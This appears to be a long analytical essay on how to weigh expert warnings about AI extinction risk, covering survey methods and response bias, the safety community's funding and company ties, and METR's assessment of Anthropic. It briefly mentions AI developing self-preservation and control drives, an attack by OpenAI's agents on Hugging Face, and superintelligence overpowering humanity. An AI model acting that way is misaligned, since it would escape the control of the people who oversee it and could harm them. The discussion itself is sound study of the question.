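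Commercial ownership makes AI harder to govern than most of the research in these cases. The American government owned the bomb, and the NIH could enforce its DNA guidelines by withholding grants. Biology already had commercial interests, and *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* records that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic gene-cloning technique in November 1974. But Congress never extended the guidelines to private companies, and firms like Biogen answered mainly to local councils. AI companies don't depend on research grants, and many of the employees who warn about the technology own shares in the companies developing it.

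A city council has less power over AI than Cambridge's had over research at Harvard. The people of Cambridge lived next to the laboratory and could regulate it as a threat to public health, but a company can train an AI model in another state or country and sell it everywhere. Councillor Barbara Ackermann raised a similar problem in 1977, when she said that if scientists couldn't do the research in their laboratories they would do it "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town.

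Secrecy matters less now than it did for Szilard, who could argue that nobody outside the project was able to form an opinion. The public has heard plenty about the dangers of AI and can say what it thinks. But insiders still know things that others don't, and some fear the consequences of speaking, which is presumably why many signers of the employees' letter on pacing withheld their names.

Recombinant DNA is the closest precedent for AI in the most important respect, because experts disagreed about whether there was a serious danger at all. Few physicists doubted what an atomic bomb would do once they had tested one, but the hazards of recombinant DNA were conjectures. Experts later came to agree that the research was safe, so sincere alarm among leading scientists can turn out to be exaggerated. Safety advocates can reply that the precautions only inconvenienced biologists for a few years,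 and that nobody could have known in 1974 that they were unnecessary. Biologists also had safeguards that many of them trusted, which allowed the Cambridge board to choose something between a ban and unrestricted research. AI researchers do not agree on whether any existing safeguard would contain a superintelligence.

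## Surveys of experts: who counts and what they agree on

When advocates say that experts fear AI, they must mean particular experts. At least five groups could claim to be the relevant ones. Two of them are the people who build AI systems and the people who study how to make them safe. Forecasters practise estimating the chances of many kinds of events. Safety engineers know how to manage the risk of rare disasters, though mostly in older technologies such as aircraft. Social scientists study how companies and governments behave under competition, which much of the danger from AI depends on.

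### Which expertise is relevant

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently without being able to do it. People acquire interactional expertise by spending a long time among those who do the work, as Collins did during his years with physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves.

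Many people have contributory expertise in training neural networks or testing current models for dangerous behaviour, but nobody has it in superintelligence, because nobody has built one. How much of these experts' knowledge applies to superintelligence depends on how closely it will resemble today's models, and they disagree about that too.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 per cent, argues that most AI researchers are not experts on AI safety. They specialise in one branch, such as computer vision, and he points out that "a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert". Field (2025) quotes the argument with approval in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

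It is a fair point, but it also counts against the advocates, because their collective statements rely heavily on the names of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who became famous for building neural networks. If only safety specialists count, the experts are a small group, many of whom joined the field because they were already worried. They know the arguments about whether AI is dangerous better than almost anyone, but few people who found the case for danger unconvincing would have taken the job.

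Faine Greenwood, who writes the newsletter Little Flying Robots, argues that the safety specialists are the wrong experts. *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Greenwood, 2026) compares AI with consumer drones. The United States regulated drones slowly, and aviation safety experts and aeronautical engineers spent years studying how one might hit a passenger jet or fall on somebody's head. Greenwood asks readers to imagine that the country had instead paid new graduates and bloggers to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones at people, while the aviation experts lost their jobs. Greenwood thinks the country is handling generative AI in almost exactly this way.

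AI companies could adopt some of aviation's habits, such as investigating every serious accident and changing the rules afterwards. An experienced air-crash investigator might well run a better inquiry into the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face than a philosopher would. But in the dog analogy, Greenwood assumes the answer to the question in dispute, because nobody is trying to breed dogs with thumbs, whereas several large companies say openly that they want to build superintelligence. Aviation experts also learned much of what they know from crashes, and nobody could learn from human extinction. Greenwood's comparison is a good argument for adding safety engineers to the people governments consult, but a weaker one for ignoring those they consult now.

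### What conference authors answered

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 survey, published in September 2026, covered 1,580 authors. Over half put the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment at 10 per cent or more, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

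The 2023 round shows how much such figures depend on the question. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report answers from 2,778 researchers, each randomly assigned one of three versions of the extinction question. The most general version asked how likely it was that further progress in AI would lead to human extinction, or to a "severe disempowerment" of humanity that was just as lasting. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

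A second version limited the question to the next hundred years. The third asked about extinction or disempowerment because people cannot control advanced AI, and its median was 10 per cent. Losing control is only one of the ways AI might destroy humanity, so this narrower question should have had the lower median. People with a definite view of the probability would probably not have doubled it because of a few extra words.

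In 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, depending on the version of the question. The "over half" of 2024 may therefore be a real rise in concern or hardly any change. The question also combines two outcomes, human extinction and permanent loss of control to AI. Someone who expects AI to take permanent charge of a living and fairly comfortable humanity should give a high number, so it is a mistake to report the result as the chance that everyone will die.

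In the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*, Grace says the general belief in a more than minuscule risk is much more telling than the exact percentage.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea of it. Researchers at University College London avoided this problem by asking more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorting the replies by hand. Extinction was not the main answer. In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the person who did most of the sorting describes the worries as far more varied, immediate and social than talk of extinction suggests. Tech Brew (2025) reported that the team concluded a few powerful people were drowning out the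 range of opinion in the field.

The two surveys can be reconciled. A researcher can think extinction has a 10 per cent chance and still name misinformation first, because misinformation is already here. People answer the open question with whatever is already on their minds, whereas Grace asks them about extinction directly, and someone who has never worried about it may still be unable to rule it out. An advocate can fairly cite the Grace surveys to show that researchers take the possibility of extinction seriously, but not that they fear it most.

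### The people who did not answer

In 2023 Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the response rate as 15 per cent. Suppose half of those who replied were worried, meaning they gave at least a 10 per cent chance. The true share of worried researchers among everyone invited could then be anywhere from 7.5 per cent, if no non-respondents were worried, to 92.5 per cent, if all of them were. By AI Impacts' account, the London survey had a response rate of 4 per cent, so a similar result there would give a range of 2 to 98 per cent. If the 2024 round had a response rate close to that of 2023, its "over half" has about the same range as the first example.

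Such extremes are very unlikely. To get the lowest figure, every worried researcher would have had to reply, but only about 8 per cent of the others could have. A milder bias is more plausible and would still matter. The table shows the true share of worried researchers if half of those who reply are worried.

| Worried researchers' chance of replying, compared with that of others | True share who are worried |
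|---|---|
| Half as high | 67 per cent |
| The same | 50 per cent |
| Twice as high | 33 per cent |
| Three times as high | 25 per cent |
| Five times as high | 17 per cent |

Self-selected groups can give very different answers. Before an event at Harvard on existential risk from AI, the organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of Grace's general question, and the mean answer was 50.5 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. AI had advanced a good deal in the two years since Grace's survey, and the changed wording may also have raised the figure. But the audience was plainly unrepresentative, because its members had chosen to attend an event on this subject.

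Grace's team tried hard to avoid over-representing researchers who were already worried about AI. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and the team paid participants. About 95 per cent of those who answered a first question finished the survey, so few can have quit because extinction came up. Only 10.3 per cent said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. If half of all respondents were worried, removing that entire group, and assuming everyone in it was worried, would lower the share only to about 44 per cent.

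AI Impacts found that women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia also replied less often. Those who did reply gave higher probabilities of disaster, so more replies from this group would have raised the overall estimate.

The best evidence against a large bias is that respondents who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little" also gave a median of 5 per cent, so enthusiasts for AI safety did not create the result. But this also makes it harder to treat the answers as expertise. If people who had thought little about the question gave the same median as everyone else, the figure probably doesn't come from special knowledge of it. AI Impacts itself calls the answers rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable. It makes the more modest claim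 that they disprove the once common assumption that nobody who worked in AI was worried.

### Are sceptics just unfamiliar with the arguments?

Severin Field surveyed experts to find out why they disagree so much. Field emailed 1,090 people and 111 responded, about 10 per cent. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

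Of the respondents, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks". This is a mild statement that a person could accept as a matter of ordinary caution. 43 per cent also agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. The result does suggest that few AI researchers find the subject ridiculous, and only 17 per cent thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

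Field also tested how well respondents knew the vocabulary of AI safety. Instrumental convergence is the idea that intelligent agents will tend to pursue certain sub-goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goal. It is one of the main reasons safety researchers expect trouble, but 63 per cent of respondents had at most heard of the term. (Field's abstract gives the share who had heard of it as 21 per cent, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Those who knew the term were less likely to think people overstate the risks. Field infers that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

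The correlation is weak, at –0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The sample includes about ten safety researchers, who are bound to strengthen the correlation because they know the terms and fear the outcome as part of their work. Astrologers likewise know more astrological terms than astronomers do and have more faith in astrology, so this kind of correlation does not by itself show that the worry is justified.

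Field's own experiment is some evidence against the inference that ignorance caused the scepticism. Each respondent read one of four short passages, assigned at random. One was by Stuart Russell on the dangers of AI, two were other warnings about technology, and the last was a Wired news article that did not mention existential risk. If ignorance caused the scepticism, the warnings should have reduced it more than the news article did. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to show that any passage had an effect. However, a few minutes' reading is little exposure to the arguments, and only 87 people reached the questions that followed.

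The answers also suggest that many respondents knew the idea of instrumental convergence but not the term. Just over half agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what the idea predicts. Academics and people in industry agreed almost as strongly as safety researchers did. The groups differed far more over whether existing methods could produce AI that does science better than the best human scientists, with safety researchers leaning towards yes and the others towards no. Sceptics on this question may understand the argument but expect the danger to arrive much later.

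Professional habit may explain part of the rest. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic who attended a safety event in October 2026, says that AI researchers got a bad name by promising too much before the "AI winters", the periods when enthusiasm for the field collapsed. Academics learned to value rigorous results and avoid predictions. They are still more cautious than others, but it is now very hard to find a task they are sure AI will not be able to do soon. If that is right, advances in AI may have removed a major reason for scepticism that a reading list on safety would not have addressed.

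### How well experts have predicted AI so far

Recent panels have asked experts for more than a single number. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025, the 272 participants rated 24 risks. For 18 of these risks, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10 per cent if things carried on as usual.

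"Catastrophic" here covers a financial loss of 100 billion dollars as well as a million deaths, so this finding is less alarming than it sounds beside Grace's results. Hurricane Katrina caused more than 100 billion dollars of damage in 2005 without threatening humanity's survival. The Delphi method also encourages participants to move towards each other's views, so the procedure itself produced part of the final agreement.

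Forecasts of when AI will reach human level are easier to check against events, and they have not been stable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares two of Grace's surveys. In 2022, the median respondent expected a 50% chance of machines matching people across most work by 2060. In 2023, that date was 2047, 13 years earlier. When the researchers asked instead about the "full automation of labor", which sounds nearly the same, the median answer differed by more than 69 years. Earlier forecasters tended to place human-level AI about 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were asked, though the evidence for this comes from a small set of predictions.

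In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared the forecasts of specialists with those of superforecasters, generalists with an outstanding record on short-term questions about world events. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, while the AI specialists' was 3 per cent. The two groups had months to debate and could earn money by arguing well, but their estimates hardly converged.

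Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6 per cent. An AI reached that standard in July 2025. The specialists' forecast was closer, but this is only weak evidence of which group is right about extinction, because a person can foresee rapid progress and still misjudge how dangerous it will be.

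The same institute now runs a standing panel of experts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (November 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. By the following October, an internal OpenAI model had solved one of them, Navier–Stokes, as Alexander (2026) mentions in passing in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. This doesn't make the forecast wrong, but if the chance of a solution were constant over the fifteen years, the forecast would imply only about a 6 per cent chance in the first year.

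The panel mostly forecast much less change than the heads of AI companies did. On the mathematics question, the company heads seem to have been closer, even though they had obvious reasons to talk up their products. That is only one question, and the panel's forecasts about jobs or electricity may prove more accurate. Still, when experts outside the leading AI companies have been wrong so far, they have mostly expected AI to progress more slowly than it did.

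### When a layperson should defer

In the autumn of 2026 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued about superintelligence in open letters. Neither builds AI. Pinker has contributory expertise in how human minds work, and Alexander has something close to interactional expertise in AI after years of writing about it. A reader who has neither kind of expertise must still decide how much weight to give each man's view.

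Pinker argues that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity and extrapolate it from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine. In Pinker's view, any real system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a convincing reason to expect the trend to stop just short of human ability. Alexander adds that the models best at translation also tend to be best at sonnets and forecasting, much as people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

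A layperson may find it hard to judge between these arguments, but can much more easily look up what each writer predicted. Alexander goes through Pinker's record from 2019 onwards. In 2022 Alexander thought larger models would stop making mistakes in very simple sums, such as adding one trophy to two others on a table. Pinker guessed they would not, and GPT-4 soon managed it. In 2023 Pinker doubted that the technology would "improve exponentially". A reader with nothing else to go on should trust Alexander more on whether AI will keep becoming more capable.

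But an opponent chose those examples, and a proper score would also count the failed predictions of people who fear AI. The record also bears on only half of Pinker's argument. Successively better models show that machines can gain ability across many tasks at once, but not how much a very intelligent machine could achieve without slow experiments in the physical world, which matters a good deal to whether it could overpower humanity. Having been right about the trophies is little reason to defer to someone on that question.

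Deferring to experts makes most sense when they largely agree and have been right before about similar questions. Structural engineers meet both conditions when they inspect a bridge. AI researchers come fairly close on the narrower question of what current models can do. But their estimates of the chance of extinction range from 0 to 100 per cent, and they can have no record of success in predicting it, because nobody would be left to check the forecast.

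Disagreement among experts does not entitle a layperson to put the risk at zero. If two good doctors disagree about whether a lump is cancer, a sensible patient asks for more tests rather than assuming it is harmless. Laypeople who reject the surveys' estimates of 5 or 10 per cent need a figure of their own, and they will find it hard to defend one small enough to ignore.

### What agreement on a probability would license

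Even if all AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent, they could all be wrong, because agreement is strong evidence only when people reach it independently. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* provides an extreme example of agreement without independence. It reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to Grace's general question. Few people would count these as 241 opinions, since the models learned from much the same human writing. AI researchers are more independent, but they read each other's papers and have seen the results of earlier surveys.

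If researchers agreed on a 10 per cent risk, politicians could no longer dismiss the danger as a fringe belief, and advocates would have a strong claim to a hearing and to research money. The divided opinion that exists now supports those claims more weakly. It is also evidence against certainty of doom, since most researchers give humanity much better odds than Yampolskiy does.

Agreement on a probability would not tell a government what to do, partly because people who agree on it can weigh the harms on each side differently. Two researchers who both put the risk at 10 per cent may also have different dangers in mind. One who fears that terrorists will use AI to make a pathogen might want companies to keep their models secret, while another who fears that a few companies will seize power might want them to share the models widely.

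In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Politicians should take notice when people want to restrain their own field. But skill in building neural networks does not make anyone an expert on the questions that determine whether a slowdown would work: what China would do, how inspectors would detect secret training runs and what the delay would mean for patients.

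Ana's and Ben's choices depended on how much a delay would reduce the risk, but Grace's extinction questions cover only how large the risk is. The Delphi study came closer to the useful question because it also asked its experts to estimate the risks if governments and companies took pragmatic measures against them. On that assumption, the number of risks with an estimated chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent fell from 18 to five. Those five included AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. They also included environmental harm, unemployment and the concentration of power, which campaigners against extinction seldom put first.

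## Studies of the safety community, its money and its independence

Safety researchers may agree partly because many of them learned the subject on the same websites and hold grants from the same few foundations. Several scholars have therefore studied the community itself, including who pays for it and how close it is to the companies it worries about.

### How the field recruits and teaches

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues examined the community's web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that people drawn to effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that effects on the far future matter most) had merged into one community, in which recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student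 might first read the argument that AI could cause extinction on a forum, follow that forum's career advice into safety research, and then publish for readers who came to the subject the same way. The study is qualitative, so it does not measure how many researchers would have reached the same views anyway.

Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* draws a similar picture from the field's history. Two small organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, produced most of the early influential articles. Many of their ideas, such as "alignment" (making an AI system's goals match human values), are still in use. Critics objected that only a minority of the organisations' members had a background in technical AI research. The subject had no degree courses, so donors paid for online ones, supported people without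 the usual credentials, and set up forums where researchers could publish without formal peer review.

Like physicists, AI safety researchers train their own successors and decide whom to fund, but experiments are less able to show that their whole field is wrong. Campos and Schiff point out that if AI never causes an extinction, nobody will be able to tell which grants helped to prevent it. Donors have to judge projects by indirect signs, which they choose based on the theory of AI risk they already hold, so a shared mistake could last a long time. The problem has eased a little now that models are capable enough to misbehave in ways researchers can observe, though such incidents are better evidence about today's models than about superintelligence.

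Surveys of effective altruists have found a group quite unlike the general public. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed more than 3,000 of them in 2022 and found that about two-thirds were men and about three-quarters were white. The respondents volunteered, so the true proportions may differ, and the results are only a rough guide to safety researchers. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says it would be false to equate the movement with AI safety, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the movement's own forum, describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now say only that they work on AI safety. Counting effective altruists therefore misses many safety researchers and includes people who work on other causes, such as malaria.

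These figures count against anyone who presents this group as a cross-section of humanity. They are no evidence about whether superintelligence would be dangerous.

### The donors

The largest funder has been Open Philanthropy, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Holden Karnofsky started its programme on AI risk in 2016, and by 2023 the foundation had granted 330 million dollars in the field, according to Campos and Schiff. Another major donor is Jaan Tallinn, who helped to create Skype and gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter and the superintelligence statement, got 10 million dollars from Elon Musk in 2015. Its biggest gift, cryptocurrency then worth about 665 million dollars, came in 2021 from Vitalik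 Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network.

Six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism gave away 1.25 billion dollars across all their causes in 2025, according to Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism*. Robinson told AFP, in a report carried by eNCA, that global health and development has for years received "much more money than AI". If that is true of these six, AI got less than half of the total, or under 625 million dollars. That is a lot for a field made up mostly of small non-profits, but a tiny fraction of what the frontier companies are worth.

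The sources of this money may soon change. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November 2026. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, notes that the sale made billionaires and multimillionaires of many employees who are effective altruists or sympathetic to the movement. Two months earlier, the philosopher Émile Torres, who calls the movement a cult, had predicted that the sale would bring it "billions and billions of dollars" (Torres, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*). If the prediction is right, many safety non-profits will depend on people who own shares in Anthropic. A campaigner for a law to slow every frontier company would then be asking donors to accept a loss, and could not be sure which of them would accept it gladly, though some would.

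### Two charges of capture

Timnit Gebru and Torres made the best-known charge of ideological capture in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four hope, in different ways, that people will transform themselves or their world through technology, and rationalists are an online community devoted to reasoning better. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members and ideas, that their ideas descend partly from twentieth-century eugenics, and that they inspired the race to build AI with general human abilities. On this view, people who want to speed up AI development and people who worry about extinction belong to one tradition. Gebru and Torres would prefer that engineers build narrow-purpose systems they can properly test.

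Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, goes further and calls the field's traditional aims "broadly pro-extinctionist". The argument starts from Nick Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, to which Cremer and Kemp also objected. Torres reads the definition as covering any event that would prevent a future utopia full of digital posthumans, including never building superintelligence. Because alignment research is meant to prevent existential catastrophes, Torres argues that aligning a superintelligence means making it bring about this utopia, in which Torres expects ordinary humans to have no place.

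Torres has the early history largely right. Campos and Schiff also trace the field's culture to transhumanism, and they record that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute began in 2000 with the aim of building general AI faster and turned to its dangers only in 2005. But the last step of Torres's argument assumes that everyone in the field accepts one founder's definition. A researcher can try to stop a chatbot from deceiving its users without wanting posthumans. The evangelical leaders who signed the superintelligence statement presumably do not want them either, and the ban they asked for would be a catastrophe under the definition Torres attacks if it lasted for ever. Torres could reply that some advocates want a ban only until someone solves alignment, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky has written of a "glorious transhumanist future". That is a good reason to ask advocates what should happen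 after a pause.

Some safety advocates now make a similar criticism of their colleagues. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published by the magazine AI Frontiers on 19 November, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruism has become too close to the AI companies and "too open to handing the future to AI". Williams wants humanists to take the lead instead. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has warned in the same magazine that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful machines. His Center organised the 2023 extinction statement, so this fear is hard to dismiss as an outsider's misunderstanding.

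The safety community's close ties to AI companies are documented. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, then the main donor to Yudkowsky's institute, and Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI 30 million dollars. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Her brother, Dario Amodei, was a key figure in effective altruism's early days but has since distanced himself from it. Joe Carlsmith, who had led research at Open Philanthropy on how much was at stake with advanced AI, also moved to Anthropic, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025).

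Campos and Schiff describe a long argument over the grant to OpenAI. Critics think it helped the company succeed and so made AI more dangerous. Defenders reply that without the grant OpenAI would have raised money from others or sought it slightly earlier, and that the grant may have bought some influence over safety. The defenders may well be right about this grant, but the same reasoning can excuse almost any dealing with an AI company, because somebody else would nearly always have supplied the money or the labour.

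Effective altruists object to being treated as a single body. Shanil Wijesinghe, who works for a Canadian non-profit, told AFP that members of the movement share values but interpret them differently, and that it has no leader or spokesperson. This makes talk of a conspiracy implausible, but it also means that nobody can answer for the movement when its members help to build the AI systems they warn about.

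### Distrusting a speaker and rejecting a claim

Critics often conclude directly from a speaker's history or funding that AI is not dangerous. Suppose a reader thinks a certain model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and then hears someone warn about it. How much the warning should change the reader's estimate depends on how much likelier that person is to give it if the danger is real than if it isn't. The numbers below are invented.

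| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A campaigner who warns about every model | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 10 per cent |
| A safety researcher whose grant depends on finding dangers | 90 per cent | 60 per cent | 14 per cent |
| An employee who must give up a fortune to speak | 50 per cent | 10 per cent | 36 per cent |

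A warning from the campaigner is worthless as evidence, so it should leave the reader's estimate unchanged at 10 per cent. To lower the estimate, the reader needs evidence about the model itself.

The last row assumes that the employee is a good judge, but a sacrifice shows only that someone believes what they say. People have given up their savings for prophecies that failed. The table also covers only cases where the reader must take the speaker's word. If a researcher publishes a repeatable experiment, other people can check the result without caring much who paid for it.

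### Do extinction warnings serve the companies?

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) sets out the main versions of the suspicion that AI companies warn of extinction for profit. Some critics see the warnings as hype, arguing that an AI able to kill everyone must also be good enough to run a company's accounts. Others see them as a distraction, because newspaper coverage of human extinction takes space from plagiarism or water use. The most popular version is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. If only a few large, well-connected firms can be trusted with a dangerous product, the law may shut out everyone else.

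Alexander considers all of these clearly false. He first argues that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. Surveys of conference authors, most of whom are academics, suggest this. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also warn of catastrophe, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. Other people have given up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

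Hinton is a weaker example than Alexander suggests, because he worked at Google until 2023 and left so he could speak freely. Some of the others are independent of the companies but not of the community that Ahmed and colleagues studied. Paul Christiano, for example, left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment non-profit, which Open Philanthropy later funded. Still, the fear is common among people with nothing to sell, which one would not expect if it were a sales pitch.

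Alexander also shows that company leaders held these fears before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. A 62-page transcript from October 2013 records Amodei debating with Yudkowsky and others how to deal with the risk from superintelligence. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise it on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested that AI laboratories form a coalition to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied by asking how the company would raise more money and win.

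This is good evidence that Amodei is sincere, and it refutes the idea that the danger was invented for investors. It does not refute a milder form of the distraction argument. Michele Loi, Müller and Spielkamp complain in their AlgorithmWatch paper that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from accountability for AI now in use, which could be true even if nobody planned it.

The argument about regulatory capture holds up even better. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who has spent years dissecting essays by technology executives, accepts that Amodei means what he writes but argues that his three proposals all benefit Anthropic. The company already works with outside evaluators, so a rule requiring them would cost its rivals more. Karpf also thinks Anthropic is winning the AI race, and a leader has less to fear from a speed limit than a firm trying to catch up. Karpf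 adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public, and the sale went ahead two months later.

This can happen without anyone lying, because people who think that AI is dangerous but that they should build it anyway take jobs at AI companies, while those who think nobody should build it mostly stay away or leave. The executives who remain will tend to prefer, and believe in, remedies that keep their own company in business.

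A proposal can help Anthropic and still be right, and Karpf agrees that all three might be good ideas. Car safety rules also suit manufacturers whose cars already pass the tests. The objection does justify letting someone other than Amodei write the details, and it suggests looking at how his company responds to measures that would hurt it. Karpf mentions an argument by former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

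### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's main answer to people who distrust AI companies is to let in outsiders such as METR. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

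Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, says flatly that it is not. The most serious objection is that some METR staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, as METR itself has disclosed, and that METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would have to step aside. Gyges also points out that METR has about 35 staff to examine a company of thousands, and that Anthropic can dismiss it at any time.

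The finances are harder to judge. METR lives on donations, has taken no funding from AI companies, and cannot accept gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Some other research groups are less strict. Epoch AI, which measures trends in AI, gets most of its money from grants and donations but acknowledges in *Support Us* that it also receives funding from large AI companies such as Google. METR does use "significant free tokens", meaning that the companies let it run their models for free. Gyges objects that tokens are the companies' main product and that METR's are worth millions of dollars. They would be worth much less to a group that did not test AI models, but METR would have to pay for them if the companies stopped providing them for free.

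METR's ban on gifts from company staff does not cover donors who have invested in the companies. Gyges traces 10 million dollars of METR's recent funding through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to Coefficient Giving, whose main funders hold stakes in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everybody understood where the money would end up, but admits that this is impossible to prove. A more direct link runs through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which METR lists as a supporter. The fund's main donor, Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. These ties mean that a donor to METR can gain when a company it evaluates does well, but they do not show that METR has softened a finding.

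These doubts can now be tested against a published case. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. Their combined time was equivalent to two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

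The finding was not especially convenient for Anthropic. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also saw a more tentative, confidential version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Outsiders could not have discovered the difference without access to the confidential version.

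Yet the public cannot check METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying it could help competitors. METR had negotiated the right to disclose this and to say whether its conclusions depended on the missing evidence. It had less freedom in its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude, which it did under confidentiality agreements with no right to publish. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says those tests were not audits. Friendships and donors matter most in cases like the 2026 assessment, where most of the key evidence is missing and readers have to rely on METR's word.

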